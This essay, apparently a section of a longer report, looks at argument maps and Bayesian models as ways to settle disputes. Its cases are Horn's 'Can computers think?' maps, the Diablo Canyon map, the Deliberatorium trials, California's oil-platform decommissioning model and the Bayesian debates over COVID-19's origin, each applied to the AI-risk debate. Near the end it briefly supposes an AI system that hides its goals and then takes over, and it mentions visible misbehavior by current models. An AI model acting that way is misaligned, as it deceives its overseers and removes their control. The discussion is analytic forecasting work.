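In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Robert Horn, working at Stanford, led a team that mapped the dispute that followed. Yoshimi (2004), a member of the team, reports in *Mapping the Structure of Debate* that they read over 400 articles and books between 1992 and 1997. They extracted 801 arguments by more than 380 authors and arranged them in 77 regions, with titles such as "Can Computers be Creative?" According to DebateGraph's *Can computers think?*, the team produced seven paper maps, each three feet by four.

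Yoshimi describes a test for whether an objection belongs where its author puts it. We turn the disputed claim into a question and ask whether the objection tries to answer it. For example, the claim might be that computers can think if they pass Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and someone might object that computers can't think because they can't be creative. This objection doesn't try to answer the question "Can computers that pass Turing's test think?", so it belongs elsewhere on the map.

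The test would work for much of the AI risk debate. The claim that training will produce bad goals becomes the question "Will training produce bad goals?", and the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms doesn't answer it. Undercuts are harder to place. Yoshimi requires an objection's conclusion to contradict a statement in its target, but an undercut attacks a step in the reasoning that the author may never have stated. The mapmaker would first have to write out that step as a premise.

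*Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate* (Horn, 1998) lists eleven rules for deciding what to include. Horn's team accepted only arguments from established publications, excluding forum discussions and emails as too short-lived. They also excluded tentative arguments, since mapmakers rarely draw a lake that "may exist". These rules would remove much of the case for AI catastrophe, though they seem sensible for a debate among academic philosophers. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and Bensinger's five premises are forum posts, and many careful people on both sides argue only that something is fairly likely.

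Horn's maps take no side, which frustrated many students. Scholars who saw them often asked, "So, what's the answer?" The main evidence that the maps were useful is one philosophy graduate student's guess that they would have saved 500 hours of reading in the first year, which the student had spent without them. But the need was real, because the relevant articles were scattered across disciplines and decades, as Saygin (2001) pointed out in *Review of Horn, R. et.al. Mapping Great Debates*.

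The maps were meant to give an overview of the debate over whether computers can think, so we shouldn't fault them for not settling it. But they did not become a running record of the debate. They were on paper, and their coverage ended before today's language models existed.

### The cost of completeness

The best figures on how long mapping takes come from the dispute over Diablo Canyon, California's last operating nuclear power plant. The Society Library, a nonprofit that maps public debates, tried to record every argument about closing it. In *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, its head, Joyce, reports 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from over 5,000 sources, ranging from seismic safety hearings to activists' TikTok videos. The work took about 8,000 hours, or four years for one full-time researcher, and averaged about 80 minutes per item. The team stopped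 when the grant ran out, leaving a map that was unfinished and too large to show on one screen.

Joyce thinks critics of argument maps misjudge who the maps are for. In her view, they are for people who need to understand a dispute, such as a council member who has to vote the next day, rather than for the people arguing. This is plausible, and she says her organization has had requests from a senator, a mediator and OpenAI's policy team. But she does not credit the Diablo Canyon map with any decision about the plant. State lawmakers extended the plant's operation to 2030, and they still have to decide whether it may run longer, as Nuclear News' *Reports look into the economics of keeping Diablo Canyon open* (2026) explains. The map is therefore good evidence of what it costs to map a dispute, but it provides no evidence that doing so influences decisions.

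### Maps that the participants build

A cheaper approach is to have the people in a debate make the map. In the Deliberatorium, which Mark Klein began developing at MIT in 2007, users enter proposals and attach arguments for and against them. Moderators reject off-topic posts and help decide where the others belong.

In an early trial at the University of Naples, engineering students discussed the future of biofuels in Italy. Gurkan, Iandoli and colleagues (2010) report in *Mediating debate through on-line large-scale argumentation* that 160 people produced about 5,000 posts in three weeks. (*A New Way to Collaborate*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the number of students as 220.) The researchers believed this was the largest online argument map yet. The students covered the subject quickly and thoroughly, but the map needed a lot of moderation to stay organized. They also talked a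 lot outside the map, possibly because its format hindered ordinary conversation.

The next trial compared the tool with an ordinary online forum. Italy's Democratic Party became interested in online discussion with its supporters after the Five Star Movement used the internet to win a large share of the vote. *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation*, by Klein, Spada and Calabretta, describes the trial, in which over 400 party members discussed electoral reform.

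The results were mixed. *Supporting argumentation in online political debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2017) found that the forum produced more activity and more ideas, and that its users thought they had collaborated better. Users of the argument map made fewer self-referential arguments and viewed and rated other people's posts more. *From shouting matches to argument maps* (Klein, Spada and Paulson, 2023), a later account of the experiment, is more favorable to the map. It reports that users found the map less intuitive but stayed about as engaged as the forum's users, interacted more and were more respectful. The two accounts may be counting different things, since viewing and rating are interactions that produce no new ideas.

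The tool's clearest benefit may be more civil discussion. Klein and Majdoubi (2024) found that structured discussion halved the number of highly toxic posts. Their explanation is that posts in an ordinary forum compete for attention, and extreme ones get noticed. On a map, an argument has its own place no matter how politely its author words it.

These trials tested how people behave with the software and did not measure whether Italy got a better electoral law. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Deliberatorium* (2021), a directory entry, listed the project as inactive in June 2023.

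### Twenty-seven oil platforms

Advocates of modeling AI risk like to cite a decision model for California's offshore oil platforms. Bernstein's *Decision framework for platform decommissioning in California* counts 27 platforms. The leases required the owners to remove each platform completely at the end of its life. The alternative was to remove only the upper part and leave the rest as an artificial reef for the fish and other animals living on it.

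A state agency started a formal review, and Ocean Science Trust, a body that links science with policy, managed the study. The resulting report was *Evaluating Alternatives for Decommissioning California's Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms* (Bernstein, Bressler and colleagues, 2010). One co-author, Max Henrion, runs Lumina, the company that makes Analytica. The team also built PLATFORM, an interactive tool that let officials and the public weigh the options themselves.

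Tools of this kind score each option on several criteria and let users decide how much each criterion matters. In an invented example, complete removal gets 100 for keeping to the lease and 0 for both marine life and savings, while partial removal gets the opposite scores. Anna gives the lease 20 percent of the weight and the other two criteria 40 percent each, so partial removal wins by 80 to 20. Ben gives the lease 60 percent and the others 20 percent each, so complete removal wins by 60 to 40. If the savings turn out to be half as large, partial removal drops to 60 for Anna and 30 for Ben, so neither changes their mind, but both would if they exchanged weights.

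The real model gave a similar result. Henrion et al. (2015) found that disagreement about preferences, especially about how important it was to keep strictly to the leases, affected the choice far more than uncertainty about facts such as costs. Another cost study would therefore probably not have ended the dispute.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, whose authors promote Analytica, reports that 20 of 22 organizations supported one plan. People closer to the project are less precise. Henrion et al. write of a "near-consensus", and Lumina's *From controversy to consensus* says that almost all stakeholders supported partial removal after the plan gained an ocean conservation fund. The fund may explain much of the agreement, since partial removal saves the owners money and the plan gave other groups a reason to want some of those savings. Without a comparison, we can't tell how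 much the model contributed.

More independent accounts confirm the law but suggest that the dispute continued. Hecht (2010), writing at UCLA that fall, said the new law allowed the state to *consider* partial removal for the first time. He described opponents as skeptical of the environmental benefits and worried about long-term effects. Some years later BOEM, the federal agency for offshore energy, still planned to compare the environmental effects of complete removal, partial removal and leaving the platforms in place.

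According to Ocean Science Trust, however, legislators altered the bill to reflect some of the study's main findings. The trust managed the study and so has an interest in its success, but its claim of influence is more specific than Betz or Horn made for their maps.

### What AI risk lacks

Diablo Canyon is not in the table below because its map has no known outcome.

| Case | Did it settle facts? | Did it expose conflicts of values? | Did it support a decision? | Who kept it current? |
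|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate engineering | No | Yes, by sorting arguments by their premises | It organized advice to a ministry | Its authors, until 2011 |
| Can computers think? | No | This was not its aim | No, it was for study and teaching | Its authors, until publication |
| Deliberatorium | No | The trials did not measure this | It collected proposals for a party | Users and moderators, during each trial |
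| Oil platforms | Partly, by estimating costs and effects | Yes, over keeping to the leases | Yes, it influenced a state law | Later studies went back to the same options |

None of the four maps settled the main factual dispute. The two that exposed conflicts of values both began with a government that had to choose from a limited set of options. The oil-platform model had the most influence and addressed the narrowest question.

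No single body comparable to the ministry or the state of California decides whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, so a map of the whole case for catastrophic AI risk has no obvious reader with a decision to make. A safety case comes closer to having one, because it is about whether one company may release one system.

Another difference is that the podcast guests' disagreements about existential risk were mostly about causes and forecasts rather than values. A conservation fund can win over people with different values, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to change a forecast. Betz and Cacean's suggestion for lasting disagreement, which is to look for policies compatible with many positions, may be more useful here. For example, someone who puts the risk at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 40 percent might both want independent tests of new models, even if neither ever persuades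 the other.

Somebody would also have to keep the map up to date, and most of these projects had money or volunteers for only a limited time. Language models have made the first draft much cheaper, and Joyce says the Society Library now builds maps ten times as large as its Diablo Canyon map. But people still have to check the drafts. At five minutes per item, checking every item once would take about 490 hours for a map the size of Diablo Canyon's, and more than two years of full-time work for one ten times as large.

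## Bayesian analyses of the origin of COVID-19

Most of the maps in earlier disputes recorded arguments without assigning probabilities. In the dispute over the origin of COVID-19, several people have tried to calculate how likely each explanation is. One side thinks the virus passed to humans from an animal, probably at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. The other thinks it escaped from a laboratory in the same city, probably the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a major center of coronavirus research. Both sides use largely the same evidence, so their results are a good test of whether a shared formal method brings people closer to agreement.

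### Rootclaim's method

Rootclaim, a project the entrepreneur Saar Wilf has been developing since 2016, applies Bayes' theorem to disputed questions. According to Rootclaim's *Inside the Calculation*, the analysts first list hypotheses that exclude each other and together cover every reasonable answer. They give each hypothesis a starting probability based on past cases. Then they estimate how probable each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis. The ratio of these probabilities for two hypotheses is a Bayes factor, and the analysts multiply the pair's starting odds by all its Bayes factors. They group pieces of evidence that share a cause to avoid counting them twice.

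Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020) compares four hypotheses. Two of them, a bioweapon and the infection of a researcher collecting wild viruses, each end up with a probability below 5 percent. The calculation for the other two, natural origin and the accidental release of a virus developed in a laboratory, is as follows.

| Evidence | Bayes factor | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|
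| Starting point | | 111 to 1 for natural origin |
| The outbreak began in Wuhan | 20 for a leak | 5.6 to 1 for natural origin |
| No natural source nearby, but early cases at the market | 2 for natural origin | 11 to 1 for natural origin |
| The genome resembles two different known viruses | 8 for a leak | 1.4 to 1 for natural origin |
| Furin cleavage site | 8 for a leak | 5.7 to 1 for a leak |
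| The virus was already well adapted to humans | 2 for a leak | 11 to 1 for a leak |
| Lax procedures at the institute | 2 for a leak | 23 to 1 for a leak |
| The institute seemed to distance itself from the virus | 2 for a leak | 46 to 1 for a leak |
| China's secretive response | 1.5 for a leak | 69 to 1 for a leak |
| No whistleblower and no published record of the virus | 2.4 for natural origin | 29 to 1 for a leak |

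The furin cleavage site is a short sequence where a human enzyme, furin, cuts the virus's spike protein, helping the virus enter cells. Closely related coronaviruses lack it. Rootclaim's final probability for a laboratory leak was 89 percent.

The table shows what a critic would need to change. The early cases at the market and another consideration together get a factor of only 2. If that factor were 10,000, the odds would be about 175 to 1 in favor of natural origin.

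### The $100,000 debate

Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions. Peter Miller, who calls himself a physics student, programmer and mountaineer, took the bet on COVID-19, although the stake was a large part of his savings. Scott Alexander held the money for a fee of $1,000 and described the debate on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

The debate took about 15 hours over three video sessions, which covered the early cases, the genetics of the virus, and how to combine the evidence. In each session, both sides presented their arguments and then answered questions for three hours. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, replaced Wilf for the genetics session. The two sides chose the judges together and paid them $5,000 each for roughly 100 hours of work. The judges were Will van Treuren, who has a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician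 with experience modeling viruses.

Both judges decided in favor of a natural origin and published Bayesian calculations, but neither relied on the calculations much. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words on the evidence before adding a calculation, and doubted that it was an appropriate way to answer the question. Van Treuren thought such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because people still use intuition to choose the evidence and the numbers.

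Alexander compared six people's calculations: those of the two debaters, the two judges, himself and Daniel Filan, who had watched the debate. A reader listed the results, shown below as odds, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*.

| Analyst | Result |
|---|---|
| Peter Miller | 500,000,000,000,000,000,000 to 1 for natural origin |
| Eric Stansifer | 1,300 to 1 for natural origin |
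| Will van Treuren | 320 to 1 for natural origin |
| Daniel Filan | 25 to 1 for natural origin |
| Scott Alexander | 16 to 1 for natural origin |
| Saar Wilf | 500 to 1 for a leak |

The results span 23 orders of magnitude. Alexander put the spread at about 7 orders of magnitude without Miller, and at a factor of 50 among the four neutral analysts, though the listed results give about 6 orders of magnitude and a factor of 80. Even a factor of 50 would turn odds of 7 to 1 for a leak into 7 to 1 against it.

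Alexander later apologized for how he had presented Miller's figures, which he called "100% trolling". During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 for a leak, before allowing for human error, and Miller had answered with even more extreme figures. Alexander then let Wilf substitute discounted figures in the comparison but left Miller's as they were. If he had used both men's undiscounted figures, the spread would have been about 30 orders of magnitude. The disagreement among the neutral analysts is better evidence about the method, because none of them was trying to make a point.

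### Choosing what counts as evidence

Some of the spread comes from differences in which facts analysts include and how they interpret them. Wilf cited reports of infections before the market cluster, including 92 possible cases that a World Health Organization team found by searching 76,253 hospital records. If those people had COVID-19, the pandemic did not begin at the market. But the team rejected all 92 after a closer look, so Alexander considers the search moderate evidence that very little of the virus was circulating before December 2019.

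People who agree on a fact can still assign it different Bayes factors. Nobody disputes that the outbreak began in Wuhan. To estimate how likely this was for a natural pandemic, Wilf divided the city's population by the urban population of East Asia and got 1.5 percent. Miller used southern China instead and got 3 percent, then suggested that the figure could be as high as 10 percent because Wuhan is a center of the wildlife trade. If a leak was certain to start in Wuhan, the Bayes factor in favor of a leak is 67 with Wilf's figure and 10 with Miller's highest.

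A search for suspicious facts will also usually find some. If we check 50 independent features of a natural virus, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of looking artificial, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. An analyst who counts that feature and ignores the other 49 will wrongly record a large factor in favor of a leak. Alexander thought this might apply to some of the coincidences in the debate, but not to the furin cleavage site, because people were discussing a leak before anyone had noticed the site.

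### Multiplying facts that belong together

Miller's extreme result came from a slide that multiplied some twenty probabilities, an example of the multiple stage fallacy. He gave a 1 in 10 chance that scientists would choose such an unusual furin cleavage site and a 1 in 20 chance that they would add another odd feature in front of it, which multiply to 1 in 200. But scientists who do one unusual thing may well do another. If the second feature has a 1 in 2 chance given the first, the combined probability is 1 in 20, ten times higher. Overstating each of twenty factors threefold would change the result by more than nine orders of magnitude.

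Deigin suggested a specific link between these features. The scientists may have wanted to learn how pandemic viruses arise in nature, and so made their changes look natural. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that they did, and that the features would then be as probable as in a wild virus. However many natural-looking features Miller lists, together they can favor natural origin by at most 20 to 1, because

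P(features, if a leak) ≥ 0.05 × P(features, if natural).

This doesn't make Deigin's suggestion likely, because someone still has to defend the 5 percent. But that number now matters more than all the separate probabilities for the features.

### Shrinking extreme factors

The first five confirmed cases were vendors at the Huanan market. Miller argued that only about 1 in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked there, so a leaked virus would have had the same chance of first appearing among them. Wilf objected that such a small probability leaves out the chance of a mistake in the argument. For example, a DNA test may have a one in a billion chance of matching a random person, but laboratories mix up samples far more often.

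We can work this into the calculation. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that Miller's argument contains a serious mistake, and that in this case a leaked virus would have had a 10 percent chance of appearing first at the market. The overall probability is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0051,

or about 1 in 200. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the 1 in 10,000 would hardly matter.

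Wilf also objected that Miller's figure is only half of a Bayes factor, because a natural outbreak might have started elsewhere too. Wilf put the chance that it would start at the market below 3 percent, which reduces the factor from 10,000 to at most 300. Wilf also thought it overconfident to give a leaked virus less than a 1 percent chance of appearing first at the market, because the market was crowded and later outbreaks in other cities had started in seafood markets. If the chance is 3 percent for a natural outbreak and 1 percent for a leak, the factor is only 3.

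Miller replied that those later outbreaks had started with infected goods brought into the markets, and that the virus had spread through the Huanan market at its normal speed. Alexander found this more convincing. In his own analysis, he divided the 10,000 by four because only part of Wuhan's wildlife trade took place at the market, then by five because Wilf disagreed so strongly. Adjusting for Wilf's disagreement is reasonable, but it is hard to see why he should divide by five rather than two or fifty.

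Wilf had already discounted his best evidence, the furin cleavage site. He said he could have argued that it had a one in a million chance of evolving naturally, but he used 1 in 20 to allow for error (Alexander elsewhere gives his factor as 30). Miller used a factor of 50 for the same evidence, so Wilf seemed to have conceded the point. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) complained that the judges had in effect averaged his cautious figures with Miller's extreme ones, which favored natural origin. The judges deny that they based their verdicts on the calculations, but the arithmetic supports Wilf's general point. In the table, "discounted" means reducing the exponent of 10 by the same proportion as Wilf did when he went from a million to 20.

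| Treatment | Furin site, for a leak | Market, for natural origin | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither discounted | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 to 1 for a leak |
| Only the furin site discounted | 20 | 10,000 | 500 to 1 for natural origin |
| Both discounted | 20 | 7 | 2.7 to 1 for a leak |

Equal discounts aren't necessarily correct either. The market argument starts from a simple count of people, while the argument about the furin site depends on how viruses evolve in places nobody has sampled. An analyst could reasonably trust the market argument more, but should then give the chance of error they assume for each.

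Discounting can go too far as well. Alexander imagines a hundred absurd reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow. Someone who, out of modesty, gives each a 1 percent chance and treats them as independent is only 37 percent sure that the sun will rise.

Wilf had another reason to distrust extreme figures. If each side has 10,000 to 1 evidence in its favor, a 1 in 10,000 coincidence must have happened whichever side is right, and a mistake in the analysis is more likely than that. Alexander accepted this and lowered some of his factors, but pointed out that very strong evidence is common in ordinary life. For example, a person who cashes a lottery check has excellent evidence of having won, even if the odds against winning were 100 million to 1.

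### What the debate changed

Wilf did not change his mind, and Rootclaim's updated analysis gave an even higher probability of a leak. In *COVID origins debate*, his reply to Alexander, he regretted that Alexander seemed not to have had time to study Rootclaim's analysis properly. Wilf agreed that this kind of reasoning is hard to get right but thought it far from impossible. He argued that the case for natural origin depended on the market evidence alone. By his calculation, removing the market evidence would shift Alexander's estimate from about 95 percent for natural origin to 94 percent for a leak. He offered Miller a written rematch with more feedback from the judges, but Miller declined.

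Alexander concluded that the method doesn't work because there is too much evidence, which is too hard to quantify. His own experience supports this. His first calculation contained errors and gave a 99.999 percent probability of natural origin, and he had planned to ignore it and keep his estimate of about 90 percent.

But he conceded that ordinary reasoning may be no better. If one person is 99 percent sure of a leak and another is 99 percent sure of a natural origin, their odds differ by a factor of about 10,000, but nobody notices because neither writes them down. He suggested that Wilf train five people and see whether they independently reach similar answers. Wilf doubted that this would convince many people, though he had no better idea. Training five people seems to me the right test, because agreement among them would at least show that the result doesn't depend on who does the calculation.

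### A calculation with four factors

The economist Andrew Levin made a more formal attempt. Levin (2025), in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, compared a leak of a laboratory-made virus with transmission from an infected animal. He started from even odds and estimated four Bayes factors, all in favor of a leak:

- The outbreak began in China: 2.3.
- Within China, it began in Wuhan: 20.
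- The early cases with no known link to the market followed the pattern they did: 27.
- The cases among the market's vendors followed the pattern they did: 12.

These multiply to about 14,900 to 1 for a leak.

Even here, the first factor involves a lot of judgment. Levin estimated that a lab leak, if one happened, had a 43.6 percent chance of happening in China. He based this on each country's number of papers on bat coronaviruses divided by its income per person, which he used as a rough measure of laboratory safety. For a natural outbreak, he used China's 19.4 percent share of the people who live within the range of bats that carry SARS-related viruses. The ratio of the two percentages is 2.25. Both methods use sensible proxies for risks that nobody has measured directly.

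Levin left the genetic evidence out of the four factors and suggested that readers could include it in their starting odds. Someone who starts at 100 to 1 for natural origin still ends up at about 150 to 1 for a leak, but without the last two factors, the same person ends up at about 2 to 1 for natural origin. Miller had treated the market cases as the strongest evidence for natural origin, but in Levin's analysis, the locations and timing of the early cases count 324 to 1 against it.

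The statistician Andrew Gelman said he didn't know whether the analysis was sound, and he had not checked the biological details himself. In *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis of the origins of covid?*, he wrote that the main difficulty was less the starting odds than the probability of the data under each hypothesis. It is unclear what counts as data, and "lab leak" and "natural origin" are composite hypotheses, meaning that each covers several different stories. Gelman considered this a general problem with such analyses.

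Michael Weissman, a physicist who favors a leak, agreed in the comments and pointed out that Levin had tested only the market version of natural origin. If a third of the initial probability of natural origin belongs to scenarios in which the virus reached humans somewhere other than the market, and these scenarios predict the pattern of cases as well as a leak does, then the last two factors together can favor a leak by at most 3 to 1 instead of 324 to 1. The overall result would fall from 14,900 to 1 to about 140 to 1.

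In his own analysis, Weissman split natural origin into the market and everything else, and leaks into modified and unmodified viruses. The same discussion also shows how hard it is to agree on the data. Enzymes used in genetic engineering can cut the virus's genome at certain sites, and Weissman counts the spacing of these sites as evidence for a leak. He put the chance of such a pattern in a natural virus between 1 in 600 and about 1 in 36. He included this evidence only after the release of draft research plans that described a similar design. Another commenter objected that the same sites occur in natural relatives of the virus. Depending on whether we include the pattern and how we estimate its probability, the factor in favor of a leak could be anything from 1 to 600.

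The dispute still centers on the market. Weissman's *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable* (Econ Journal Watch, September 2026) argues that the virus reached humans earlier and somewhere else. Rasmussen's *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak* argues that the evidence as a whole fits transmission at the market and contradicts every proposed version of a leak.

### A past event and a future one

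The problem of composite hypotheses also arises for AI. "AI catastrophe" covers both a sudden takeover by a system that had hidden its goals and a slow loss of control to systems whose faults everybody could see. Visible misbehavior by today's models fits the second scenario better than the first. The Bayes factor of this misbehavior for AI catastrophe therefore depends partly on how likely we thought each scenario was beforehand.

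One-sided discounting could also distort a comparison of AI forecasts. Suppose a pessimist's arguments imply a 99 percent chance of catastrophe and a skeptic's imply 0.1 percent. Combining these by the geometric mean of their odds gives 24 percent. If only the pessimist allows for mistakes in the arguments and lowers the estimate to 60 percent, the combined forecast drops to 4 percent. Anyone combining such forecasts should first ask both people whether their figures allow for such mistakes.

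More evidence doesn't guarantee agreement. The neutral COVID-19 analysts had genomes, case records and samples from the market, but their estimates still differed slightly more than Soares's and Carlsmith's odds on the same six premises, which differ by a factor of about 40. Carlsmith's reviewers also gave widely differing estimates.

Someone could still discover the origin of COVID-19, for instance from laboratory records or samples taken from animals in 2019. Analysts can also draw on past cases. Levin lists eight pandemics between 1900 and 2018, all of which came from animals, and analysts can count past laboratory accidents. By contrast, giving today's AI incidents a Bayes factor requires estimating how often they would occur in worlds that later suffer a catastrophe, and nobody has observed such a world. People can also still prevent an AI catastrophe, perhaps because a forecast alarmed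 them.

AI is easier to study than the origin of COVID-19 in one respect. Researchers cannot rerun the outbreak, but they can repeat a test on the same AI model many times, changing one condition at a time. The results may not hold for much more powerful models, however.
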